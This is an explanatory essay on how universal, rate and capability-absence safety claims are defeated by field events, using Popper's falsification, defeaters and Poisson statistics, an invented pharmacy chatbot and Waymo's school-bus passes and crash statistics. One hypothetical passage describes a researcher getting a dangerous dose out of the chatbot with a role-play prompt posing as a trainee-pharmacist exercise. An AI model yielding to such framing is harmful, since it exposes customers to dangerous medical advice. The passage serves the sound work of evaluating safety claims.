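# How the logical form of a safety claim determines which events in use defeat it

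## Safety claims, their logical forms and what it means to defeat one

A safety case is an organised set of reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Companies write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, and in the last few years AI developers and governments have begun to consider them for AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where assurance once meant following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could follow the rules without thoroughly examining whether its plant was safe. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. A regulator or board then uses the reviewed case to decide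 whether the system may go into use. Critics object that safety cases can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well the practice works.

Developers usually make the safety argument before a system is in use. A field event is something people observe in real use, rather than in a planned test, that may bear on a safety claim. Whether a field event defeats the safety case depends heavily on the kind of claim the developer made. A single bad event refutes the claim "this will never happen", but it may be expected under the claim "this will happen very rarely".

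### Claims, arguments and evidence

Most recent work on AI safety cases divides them into claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to overlook, but good test results don't show that a system is safe until someone explains why results of that kind bear on the use in question. A safety case also needs a scope, meaning the conditions under which the developer stands by it.

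In an invented example, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer adults' questions about non-prescription medicines. A filter compares every dose in the chatbot's answers with a table of maximum doses and blocks any answer that exceeds it. Before launch, the developer put 300,000 test questions to the chatbot, and a checking program found no dangerous dose in the answers. The argument is that the test questions resemble what customers ask, so the clean test makes a dangerous answer improbable in real use. After launch, the chatbot answers a customer's question about a headache by recommending two grams of paracetamol every two hours, which adds up to six times the usual daily maximum. The customer notices, takes nothing and complains.

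Was the safety case wrong? That depends on which of the following claims the developer had made.

| Form | Notation | The chatbot's version |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | ∀x ∈ S: ¬H(x) | No answer in scope contains a dangerous dose ("never") |
| Rate claim | λ ≤ r | Dangerous doses occur at most once in 100,000 answers |
| Capability-absence claim | ∀m ∈ E: ¬D(m, T) | No method in class E makes the chatbot give a dangerous dose ("cannot") |

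In the universal claim, S is the set of cases in scope and H(x) means that case x is harmful, so the claim is that no case in scope is harmful. In the rate claim, λ is the expected number of harms per unit of exposure and r is the stated limit. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in answers for a chatbot, miles for a car or reactor-years for a power station. A comparative claim replaces r with the rate of some baseline, such as human pharmacists. In the capability-absence claim, E is a class of elicitation methods, which are the prompts, tools, software and further training that people use to bring out what an AI model can do. D(m, T) means that method m gets the system to do task T.

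The three claims differ in strength. If E includes ordinary customers' questions, then "cannot" implies "never", and "never" implies that the rate is below any positive limit. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a chatbot may go for years without giving a dangerous dose only because nobody asked the question that would have produced one.

Lee and colleagues classify safety claims differently. From a review of 112 studies, they derive three types: assertion-based claims, which present a system as safe outright or as safe as some comparator; constraint-based claims, which tie safety to operating limits such as text-only input from authorised staff; and capability-based claims, which base safety on something the system cannot do. One of their examples of an assertion is that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments". A single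 harmful summary refutes this claim if "acceptably safe" means that harmful summaries never occur, but probably doesn't if it means that they are rare. The label "assertion-based" fits either reading. Constraint-based claims have the same ambiguity within their operating limits. Numbers appear mostly at a later stage, among the types of argument, where one example is a misclassification rate no higher than the human baseline at 95% confidence.

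The categories overlap by design and are meant to help people write safety cases, which they may do well. But they don't separate universal claims from rate claims, the distinction that matters to someone handling a customer complaint. The paper's review suggests that this gap is common in the literature. Many of the studies compare a system with a baseline without setting a numerical threshold or a limit on tolerable failures, and no more than about a tenth connect their claims to monitoring in operation.

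### Why one case can refute "never"

Karl Popper pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a law of nature amounts to a statement that something does not exist. The conservation of energy, for example, can be written as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Anyone who accepts a single report of such a machine must give up the law. But no number of failed machines would prove it, because nobody can search the whole world, past and future, for one that works. Experience can therefore refute a universal statement but cannot prove it. The reverse is true of a statement of existence, since one white raven proves that white ravens exist and no number of black ones refutes this.

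By *modus tollens*, if a claim C implies a consequence p, and p is false, then C is false. For example, "No answer in scope contains a dangerous dose" implies that an in-scope answer about a headache doesn't contain one. If that answer does contain a dangerous dose, the claim is false, even if millions of earlier answers were harmless.

Popper had unlimited statements in mind, whereas safety claims have a scope. Someone could verify that none of last month's answers was dangerous by reading them all. But a safety case has to support a decision about answers the chatbot has not yet given, and the asymmetry between verifying and falsifying applies fully to claims about those.

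The event does not show why the claim failed. The developer derived "never" from several premises: the filter runs on every answer, its table of maximum doses is right, and it recognises a dose however the chatbot writes it. Popper noted that a refutation of this kind shows that something in the set of premises behind the failed prediction is false, but not which premise. People can therefore always keep the part of a theory they value most and blame something else, and sometimes they are right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* includes his example of the planet Uranus, which strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune in 1846.

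Popper accepted that rescue because the new supposition could itself have failed. The pharmacy's engineers might suppose that the filter reads only digits, and that this answer slipped through because the chatbot had spelled the dose out in words. They can test that by feeding the filter other doses in words. Calling the answer a freak occurrence gives them nothing to test. Adding a qualification after the fact doesn't save the claim either. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of the same book, Popper allows changes of definition but treats the result as a modified system that must be examined afresh. If the company now promises that the chatbot will never give a dangerous dose *in digits*, the original claim is still false, and the new, weaker claim needs its own safety case.

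### When to accept a counterexample

All this assumes that the dangerous answer really happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* distinguishes the logic of refutation from its practice. One genuine counter-instance is logically enough, but in practice bias or a faulty measurement can produce a false one, so somebody has to decide whether to accept the observation. Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which the jurors reach under agreed rules and on the evidence in front of them, and which a court can later overturn.

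Popper wrote in *Falsifiability* that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and he counted a theory as refuted only when someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it. He was thinking of the laboratory, where every physicist has met effects that show up for a while and then vanish.

Popper's rule that a refuting event must be repeatable would be a bad one for the pharmacy if applied literally. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The engineers might put the customer's question to the system five hundred times and never see the dangerous dose again. But the claim "no answer in scope contains a dangerous dose" covers every answer, including those that will never recur, so the answer the customer saw still counts. Other people need to be able to check whether the log is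 authentic, whether this version of the chatbot was in scope, and whether the dose is dangerous for an adult. If the record passes those checks, the event refutes the claim even if nobody can reproduce it. This keeps the point of Popper's rule, which was that anyone should be able to check a refutation, without requiring the event itself to repeat.

### Why one case seldom refutes a rate

The claim "at most once in 100,000 answers" is different because a statement of probability rules out no particular set of observations. Popper illustrated this with a coin. Suppose someone estimates that heads and tails are equally likely, and the coin then comes up heads every time. In practice everyone would drop the estimate. But the results don't logically contradict it, because a fair coin has some probability above zero of giving any finite run of heads, and such runs are to be expected in a long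 enough series of tosses.

Scientists regularly reject such statements. According to Popper, they do so by choosing to follow a rule that treats highly improbable events as if the hypothesis had ruled them out. He asked where high improbability begins, and in a later note he left the question of degree to mathematical statistics. Statistical tests of rates are ways of drawing that line, but where to draw it remains a choice, and that choice ought to be made before the data are seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Popper's demand, made about tests in general, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

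For the chatbot the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the true rate sits exactly at the limit and that each answer carries the same small risk, independently of the others. The chance of at least one dangerous dose in *n* answers is then

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

At the highest rate the claim allows, one would expect ten dangerous doses in a million answers, so a single complaint by then suggests that the true rate is lower. After 100,000 answers, the chance of at least one dangerous dose is about 63%, so a complaint would be unsurprising. Within the first 1,000 answers, the chance is only about 1%. If the complaint arrived that early, a company that had decided beforehand to reject the claim whenever the data had a chance below 5% would have to reject it, while a company with a cut-off of 0.1% would keep it. The customer's experience is the same in every case, and whether the claim is rejected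 depends on how many answers the system had given and which cut-off the company had chosen.

A single event can do more damage than this to a rate claim if the engineers can reproduce it. Suppose they rerun the customer's question many times and get a dangerous dose in one run out of ten. In the logs, questions of this kind account for one in 5,000 of all the chatbot's answers. This source alone would then produce one dangerous dose in 50,000 answers, which is twice the stated limit. That is strong evidence against the rate claim, although only one customer has ever complained. Very little of the evidence comes directly from the complaint, which mainly helped the engineers decide what to test.

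### Why "cannot" is a universal claim over methods

The claim that an AI model cannot do task T usually means that no method in class E gets the system to do T. The word "cannot" makes this sound like something one could establish by inspecting the machine, as one might establish that a car has no reverse gear. But it is a universal claim about methods, just as other safety claims are universal claims about answers, and its denial is the existential claim that some method in E works. Popper's asymmetry therefore applies in full, since one working method refutes the claim, while any number of failed methods leaves open the possibility that an untried one will work.

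The customer's question about a headache was itself a method, though an unintended one. If E includes ordinary questions, the event refutes both "cannot" and "never". An event can also refute "cannot" alone. Suppose that no customer ever received a dangerous dose, but a security researcher extracted one with a long prompt posing as an exercise for trainee pharmacists. This refutes "cannot" if E covers prompts of that sort. It does not refute "never", as a claim about customers' questions, or the claim about the rate.

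The developer's choice of E therefore affects both how useful the claim is and whether tests can establish it. If E contains only the methods the testers tried, the claim is provable but nearly useless. Including every method anyone might ever invent would make the claim useful, but no test could come close to establishing it.

A failed search is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search. It can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Let *q* be the probability that the testers miss an ability the model has, and *f* the probability that they report one it lacks, perhaps because they misread a transcript. A search that finds nothing favours absence by a ratio of (1 − *f*)/*q*, and one that reports a success favours presence by (1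 − *q*)/*f*. If a search is weak, with *q* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.01, finding nothing gives a ratio of 1.1, which is almost no evidence, while a reported success gives 10. If a better search brings *q* down to 0.05, finding nothing gives about 20 and a success 95. These numbers are invented, but a reported success remains stronger evidence than a failed search as long as false alarms are rarer than misses.

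Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018) that Popper thought scientists want bold conjectures and "ingenious and severe attempts to refute them", rather than highly probable hypotheses. The practical advice for somebody testing an AI model is much the same on either view, since a test that would have missed an ability anyway lends almost no support to the claim that the ability is absent.

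A system can succeed at a task by luck without having the ability to do it. A program that types random four-digit codes will probably open a given lock within its first 10,000 tries, but nobody would say it can pick locks. An ability can be used repeatedly, so Popper's requirement of a reproducible effect suits "cannot" rather well, although it was too strict for "never". Evaluators can therefore state in advance what success rate counts as doing the task. The definition of T then includes a rate, but the claim is still universal over methods.

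### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

An event can also damage a safety case without showing that a claim is false. A defeater is a reason to stop accepting a claim or the argument for it, and philosophers, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the support offered for the claim doesn't support it, whether or not the claim is true. Pollock's standard illustration was an object that looks red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it removes the reason for thinking it red, but doesn't show that it is some other colour.

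The dangerous dose rebuts "never", but if it arrived after a million answers, it does not rebut "at most once in 100,000". However, the engineers have confirmed their suspicion that the filter reads only digits, and they now discover that the program that checked the 300,000 test answers uses the same code, so it would have missed any dose written in words. Until this discovery, the clean test was respectable evidence, because a chatbot that gave dangerous doses at a rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Now the test is little evidence about doses in words, and the customer has just shown that the chatbot sometimes writes them that way. The true rate may well be under the limit, but the test no longer gives a good reason to think so.

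Undercutting a claim doesn't require a harmful event, either. An engineer reading the checking code before launch could have found the same flaw, and the rate claim would have lost the same support with no customer involved. A company that watches only for harms will miss these defeaters.

Real safety arguments often rest one form of claim on another, so a single finding can rebut one claim and undercut the argument for the claim above it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an advanced AI model whose objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. No record of use could check that figure directly. Even if the true probability were one in a thousand per year, ten thousand times the limit, a year would still pass without such an event 999 times out of 1,000. The sketch therefore supports the rate claim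 with a capability-absence claim, that the model falls short of certain "red lines" of dangerous ability. It also leaves a margin for progress in elicitation, which covers a year's expected improvement in prompts and surrounding software and some further training. Beyond that margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't vouch for its soundness. Suppose a tester using a method within that margin gets the model across a red line. The finding rebuts the claim of inability outright. It also removes the developer's stated reason for believing that the yearly probability of catastrophe is at most one in ten million. The probability may still be that low, because it also depends on who has access to the model, what they want and what safeguards are in place. But the developer would now need a different argument to show it.

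## Driverless cars: a rule about school buses and a rate of crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities. The claim that these cars stop for stopped school buses is universal, because traffic law does not excuse an occasional lapse. Waymo itself advertises a comparative claim about rates, that its cars have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. Since the autumn of 2025 the cars have broken the school bus rule many times, while their published crash rate has stayed far below the human one.

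### Passes in Austin and Atlanta

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. Texas also requires drivers to remain stopped until the signals end.

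The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses that film vehicles passing illegally. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had made 19 illegal passes since the school year began, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets in the hours when children travel to and from school, about eight hours a day. Waymo refused. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine passes since May 2025, although Reuters has given the number as six.

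Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had long been designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in school-bus passes. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, then recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formality because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them. The report lists 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

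The passes continued. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports one on 1 December. By late January the Austin count was 23, according to Blad, and Waymo had received at least four violations since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

Two federal agencies are investigating. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. In November 2026 it moved to a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query, still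 open on 20 November 2026, can lead NHTSA to demand a new recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

### Why a harmless pass refutes the rule

In the notation for universal claims, S is the set of encounters between a Waymo car and a school bus that has stopped with its signals on, and H(x) means that in encounter x the car passes the bus before the signals turn off. Because H(x) does not require an injury, a pass on an empty street refutes "no Waymo car passes a stopped school bus" as fully as a pass that kills a child.

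Lawmakers had good reason not to limit the rule to passes that injure a child. A driver passing a school bus usually can't know whether a child is about to step out from in front of it, so whether the pass is harmless or fatal is often luck. Collisions with children at school buses are also rare, and a community that waited for one before acting would not learn that a driver was dangerous until a child had been hurt or killed.

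Waymo's public answers are mostly about rates. In the recall report it conceded that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision, but added that the car's sensors kept working throughout. Its chief safety officer told CBS News in January that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers". That may be true. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that human drivers in Austin still make a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district installed its cameras. But there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which group is worse. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups. Even if Waymo's rate were lower, that would support only the comparative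 claim, because its cars would still have broken the rule.

### What a pass after the fix refutes

Once Waymo had updated its cars, the claim that it had fixed the fault could also be tested. Austin ISD's lawyers understood this claim broadly. They said Waymo had assured them on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the issue, and for a school district the issue is cars passing buses. Read this way, the claim is universal again. It covers each car from the time it gets the new software, and a single pass by an updated car defeats it.

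The lawyers complained of five passes that happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, but the company did not finish installing the fix until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may have been running the old software. The pass on 1 December and those in January happened after the installation was finished.

In the recall report, Waymo describes the remedy more narrowly, saying that the new software no longer puts getting out of other vehicles' way ahead of staying still for a school bus. A later pass refutes this only if it had the same cause, and the best-documented one apparently didn't. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin. After three human drivers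 went past the bus, the car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver went past before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on with the stop arms still out, followed by a fifth human driver.

Waymo could therefore say without contradiction that it had fixed the fault it found in October and that its cars were still passing school buses. But fixing that one fault does little to reassure the school district. The remote agent is part of the system that decides whether the car moves, so a safety case for the whole service has to cover that agent's mistakes as well as the software's.

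NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the fix achieved nothing. Less than three months separated the faulty release from the end of the rollout, whereas NHTSA opened its query almost a year later, so even a much lower rate could have produced more passes in the longer period. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises the filing. Most of the passes that Austin had made public by January came before the fix, so the total must include a good many others. These details matter a great deal for the claim that the fix made passes rarer, but not for the claim of a cure, which one pass after the fix was enough to defeat.

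### Fewer serious crashes per mile

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called Safety Impact. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
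| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars used, which excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Since people don't report every injury crash to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for injuries of any kind, using a federal estimate that about 32% go unreported. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, so the human rate for those may be too low. But a Waymo crash counts as serious only after the company obtains a police report confirming the severity, so a few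 of those may be missing too.

Chance does not plausibly explain why Waymo had three crashes rather than the 58 expected at the human rate. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, the probability of so low a count would be far less than one in a billion. The 58 is more open to doubt, because it depends on the benchmark used for human drivers. If that benchmark were more than seven times too high, the difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. That would be a large error, but such benchmarks are sensitive to the data used. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the type of road alone makes a fivefold difference to the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania. Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has long criticised the industry's safety claims, and William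 Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. Waymo's exclusion of freeways removes much of the difference due to road type, but other differences remain, such as weather and the age and sobriety of drivers.

Critics also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average American fleet that includes many old ones, so automatic emergency braking deserves some of the credit. Koopman and Widen call it a "risk subsidy" when added equipment hides the fact that the computer driver makes a car less safe. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the whole driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore accounts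 for very little of the gap in that study.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of the American car insurers, independently checked Waymo's crash rate by comparing about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. Waymo must report even trivial contact to the government, so the researchers read the crash reports and judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 reports they reviewed, which covered all automated vehicles on public roads, met that standard. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results: Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher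 in Austin, where the IIHS considered the sample small.

This is good support for the claim that Waymo's cars crash less, and weaker support for any exact percentage. It isn't fully independent, since Waymo volunteers the mileage data. Other companies don't have to publish theirs. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough for monitoring a large expansion. In the same article, Koopman complains that aggregate dashboards can work as public relations by playing down unusual cases and minor incidents.

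Such a dashboard leaves out events like the school bus passes, because no car hit anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass had a one in a thousand chance of ending in a collision with a child. Austin's 23 passes would then have produced 0.02 collisions on average, too few to detect among the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record. Safety engineers therefore also count events such as the passes, and call these counts safety performance indicators.

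A crash that injures someone can leave both claims standing, even though the pass in Austin refuted one of them without hurting anyone. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car struck a girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. She suffered minor injuries, and federal investigators took the collision very seriously. It adds at most one to the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's statistics, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, so the comparative claim stands. No school bus appears to have been involved, so the collision doesn't affect the rule about buses either.

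### Counting events against a rate

The arithmetic that tested the chatbot's rate claim against a single complaint extends to any number of events. Suppose a claim allows at most *r* harms per mile, and a fleet has driven *E* miles. At the limit of the claim one would expect *m* = *rE* harms. If harms occur independently of one another and at a constant rate, their number N follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing *k* or more is

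P(N ≥ k) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!).

As before, the claim falls if this chance is below a cut-off chosen in advance, here 5%.

One death per 100 million miles is a natural limit to test because it is slightly below the rate for American drivers, which has been around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the limit | Chance of one or more | Deaths needed to reject at 5% |
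|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.03 | 3% | 1 |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% | 4 |
| 271 million | 2.7 | 93% | 7 |

If the claimed rate is correct, we would expect one death in 100 million miles. The chance of two or more is 26%, of three or more 8%, and of four or more only 1.9%, so four deaths would cast doubt on the claim. After 3 million miles, a single death would be enough to do so.

The same test can also support Waymo. The company says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In the autumn of 2025, it received the 12 citations listed in the recall report within about seven weeks. At that rate, the probability of even ten school weeks without a citation would be less than one in ten million. If the authorities have kept issuing citations as they did before,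 passes have become much rarer. That condition matters because a pass doesn't always lead to a citation, and the first pass Waymo found in its own data had not.

### One death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator behind the wheel was supposed to intervene. Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

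Most estimates are that Uber's test cars had driven themselves two to three million miles by then. A fleet that kills one person per 100 million miles has a 2% chance of at least one death in two million miles and a 3% chance in three million. The estimates are rough, but the chance only reaches 5% at about 5.1 million miles, well above them. After a single death, someone who had chosen a 5% cut-off would therefore have to reject the claim that Uber's test cars were as safe as one death per 100 million miles, but someone who had chosen a 1% cut-off would not.

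The death is much weaker evidence of Uber's true rate. One event in three million miles gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.7 to 158 deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet may have been anywhere from slightly worse than human drivers to a hundred times worse.

There is also a selection problem, since people test Uber's record because Uber had the death. If five companies had each driven three million miles with a death rate right at the claimed limit, there would have been about a 14% chance that at least one of them had a death, and that company would have failed the same test. This considerably weakens the statistical case against Uber, and it is a reason to name both the fleet and the cut-off before the data come in.

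The cause of the death strengthens the case against a low rate. Koopman and Widen, citing the NTSB's investigation, note that the software's poor handling of pedestrians outside official crosswalks contributed to the death. People cross roads away from crosswalks all the time. A known and recurring weakness is much stronger evidence against a low rate than the count alone, as with the chatbot whose dangerous answer the engineers could reproduce.

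### Miles without a death

By contrast, it takes many miles without a death to support the claim that the rate is low. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *E* miles is e⁻ʳᴱ, which falls to 5% when *rE* is about 3. So after *E* miles without a death, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*E*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one death per 100 million miles therefore takes 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

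Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Taking the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone.

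The software researcher Derek Jones finds the 400 years silly. On a mailing list for safety engineers, in an exchange reproduced in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he asks why anyone would assume only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability at City St George's, University of London, replied that this answers a different question. Kalra and Paddock asked how one can know that a vehicle is safe enough *before* deploying it in large numbers, and a fleet of 100,000 cars assumes that it is. Waymo illustrates both points. It added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace even 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years, but it has long had more than a small test fleet. It still doesn't have enough miles to report deaths separately from serious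 injuries, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

The rule of three also ignores everything except the miles, including what is known about how the car was built. Strigini argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence one already had. Bayesian statistics does this by starting from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rates, and updating it on the evidence. But a full prior is hard to justify, and an optimistic one can assume the conclusion. Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to address this. The assessor states only a partial prior, such as a probability θ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious design target ε. The method then uses the prior that gives the claim the least support while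 still agreeing with that statement.

If the claim is that the rate is at most *p*, where *p* is higher than ε, and the cars have driven *E* miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at the target and the rest just above *p*. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

θe⁻ᵋᴱ / (θe⁻ᵋᴱ + (1 − θ)e⁻ᵖᴱ).

If *p* is one death per 100 million miles and the design target is a tenth of that, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target needs only 83 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim. One who is 50% sure needs 327 million, which is more than the rule of three requires, and one who is 10% sure needs 571 million. The driving record is therefore most useful when the engineering evidence is already good. That evidence needs its own argument, and if something undermines it, the required mileage rises even if nothing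 has happened on the road.

A death is a particular problem for the conservative method. An assessor who says only that they are 90% sure the rate is below the target might have put that entire 90% on a rate of exactly zero. A rate of zero means "never", so one death refutes it and, in the worst case, leaves the assessor with no confidence that the rate is below the target. To avoid this, the assessor has to add and defend a floor, a rate so low that no real car could do better.

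In their basic form, all of these methods assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same while the miles add up. Strigini accepts that this is normally false. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic, and he and his colleagues have worked on versions that allow for changes to the car or its use. Les Chambers, an engineer on the same mailing list, argues that changing a single line of code invalidates any claim that rests on safe operating hours. That seems too strong, since most changes to a car's software have little to do with most of its crashes. But Waymo's release of August 2025 is an example of what worries him. It changed how the cars predict other road users, which led them to drive past school buses, and no one could have foreseen this from the tens of millions of miles they had driven before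 the change.

The cars' surroundings change too. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 271 million miles don't cover freeway driving. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Those incidents don't contradict the published crash rate, because they happened on roads it excludes.

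The assumption that harms are independent is also weaker for driverless cars than for human drivers. Koopman and Widen point out that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A single event that exposes a shared fault can discredit the model on which a crash rate is based, as Fukushima did for nuclear reactors, even when the number of crashes is still within the limit.

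### Patterns of harm inside a good average

Koopman and Widen argue that even if Waymo's comparative claim is true and stays true, this wouldn't be enough to make the cars acceptably safe. They accept that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but consider this only one of several necessary conditions. In one of their hypothetical cases, published before the events in Austin, driverless cars halve the number of road deaths, but every person they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining one is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Few people would call either outcome safe, even though the net rate would improve greatly.

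They have two complaints about such cases. One is that the technology transfers risk from some people to others who may be more vulnerable and may get nothing in return. The other is that the harm comes from driving that would count as negligent if a human did it, and courts don't let people offset negligence against a good record.

The reply is that holding back a safer technology also kills people. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, argued in 2017 that driverless cars should go into use once they are even modestly safer than human drivers, because many people would die while waiting for nearly perfect ones. The same reasoning applies to Austin ISD's demand that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours. By Waymo's own figures for Austin, its cars have 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. At those rates, every million miles that passengers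 switched from Waymo to average human drivers would add nearly three injury crashes. Those injuries would be as real as an injury to a child at a bus stop, though nobody could say in advance who would be hurt.

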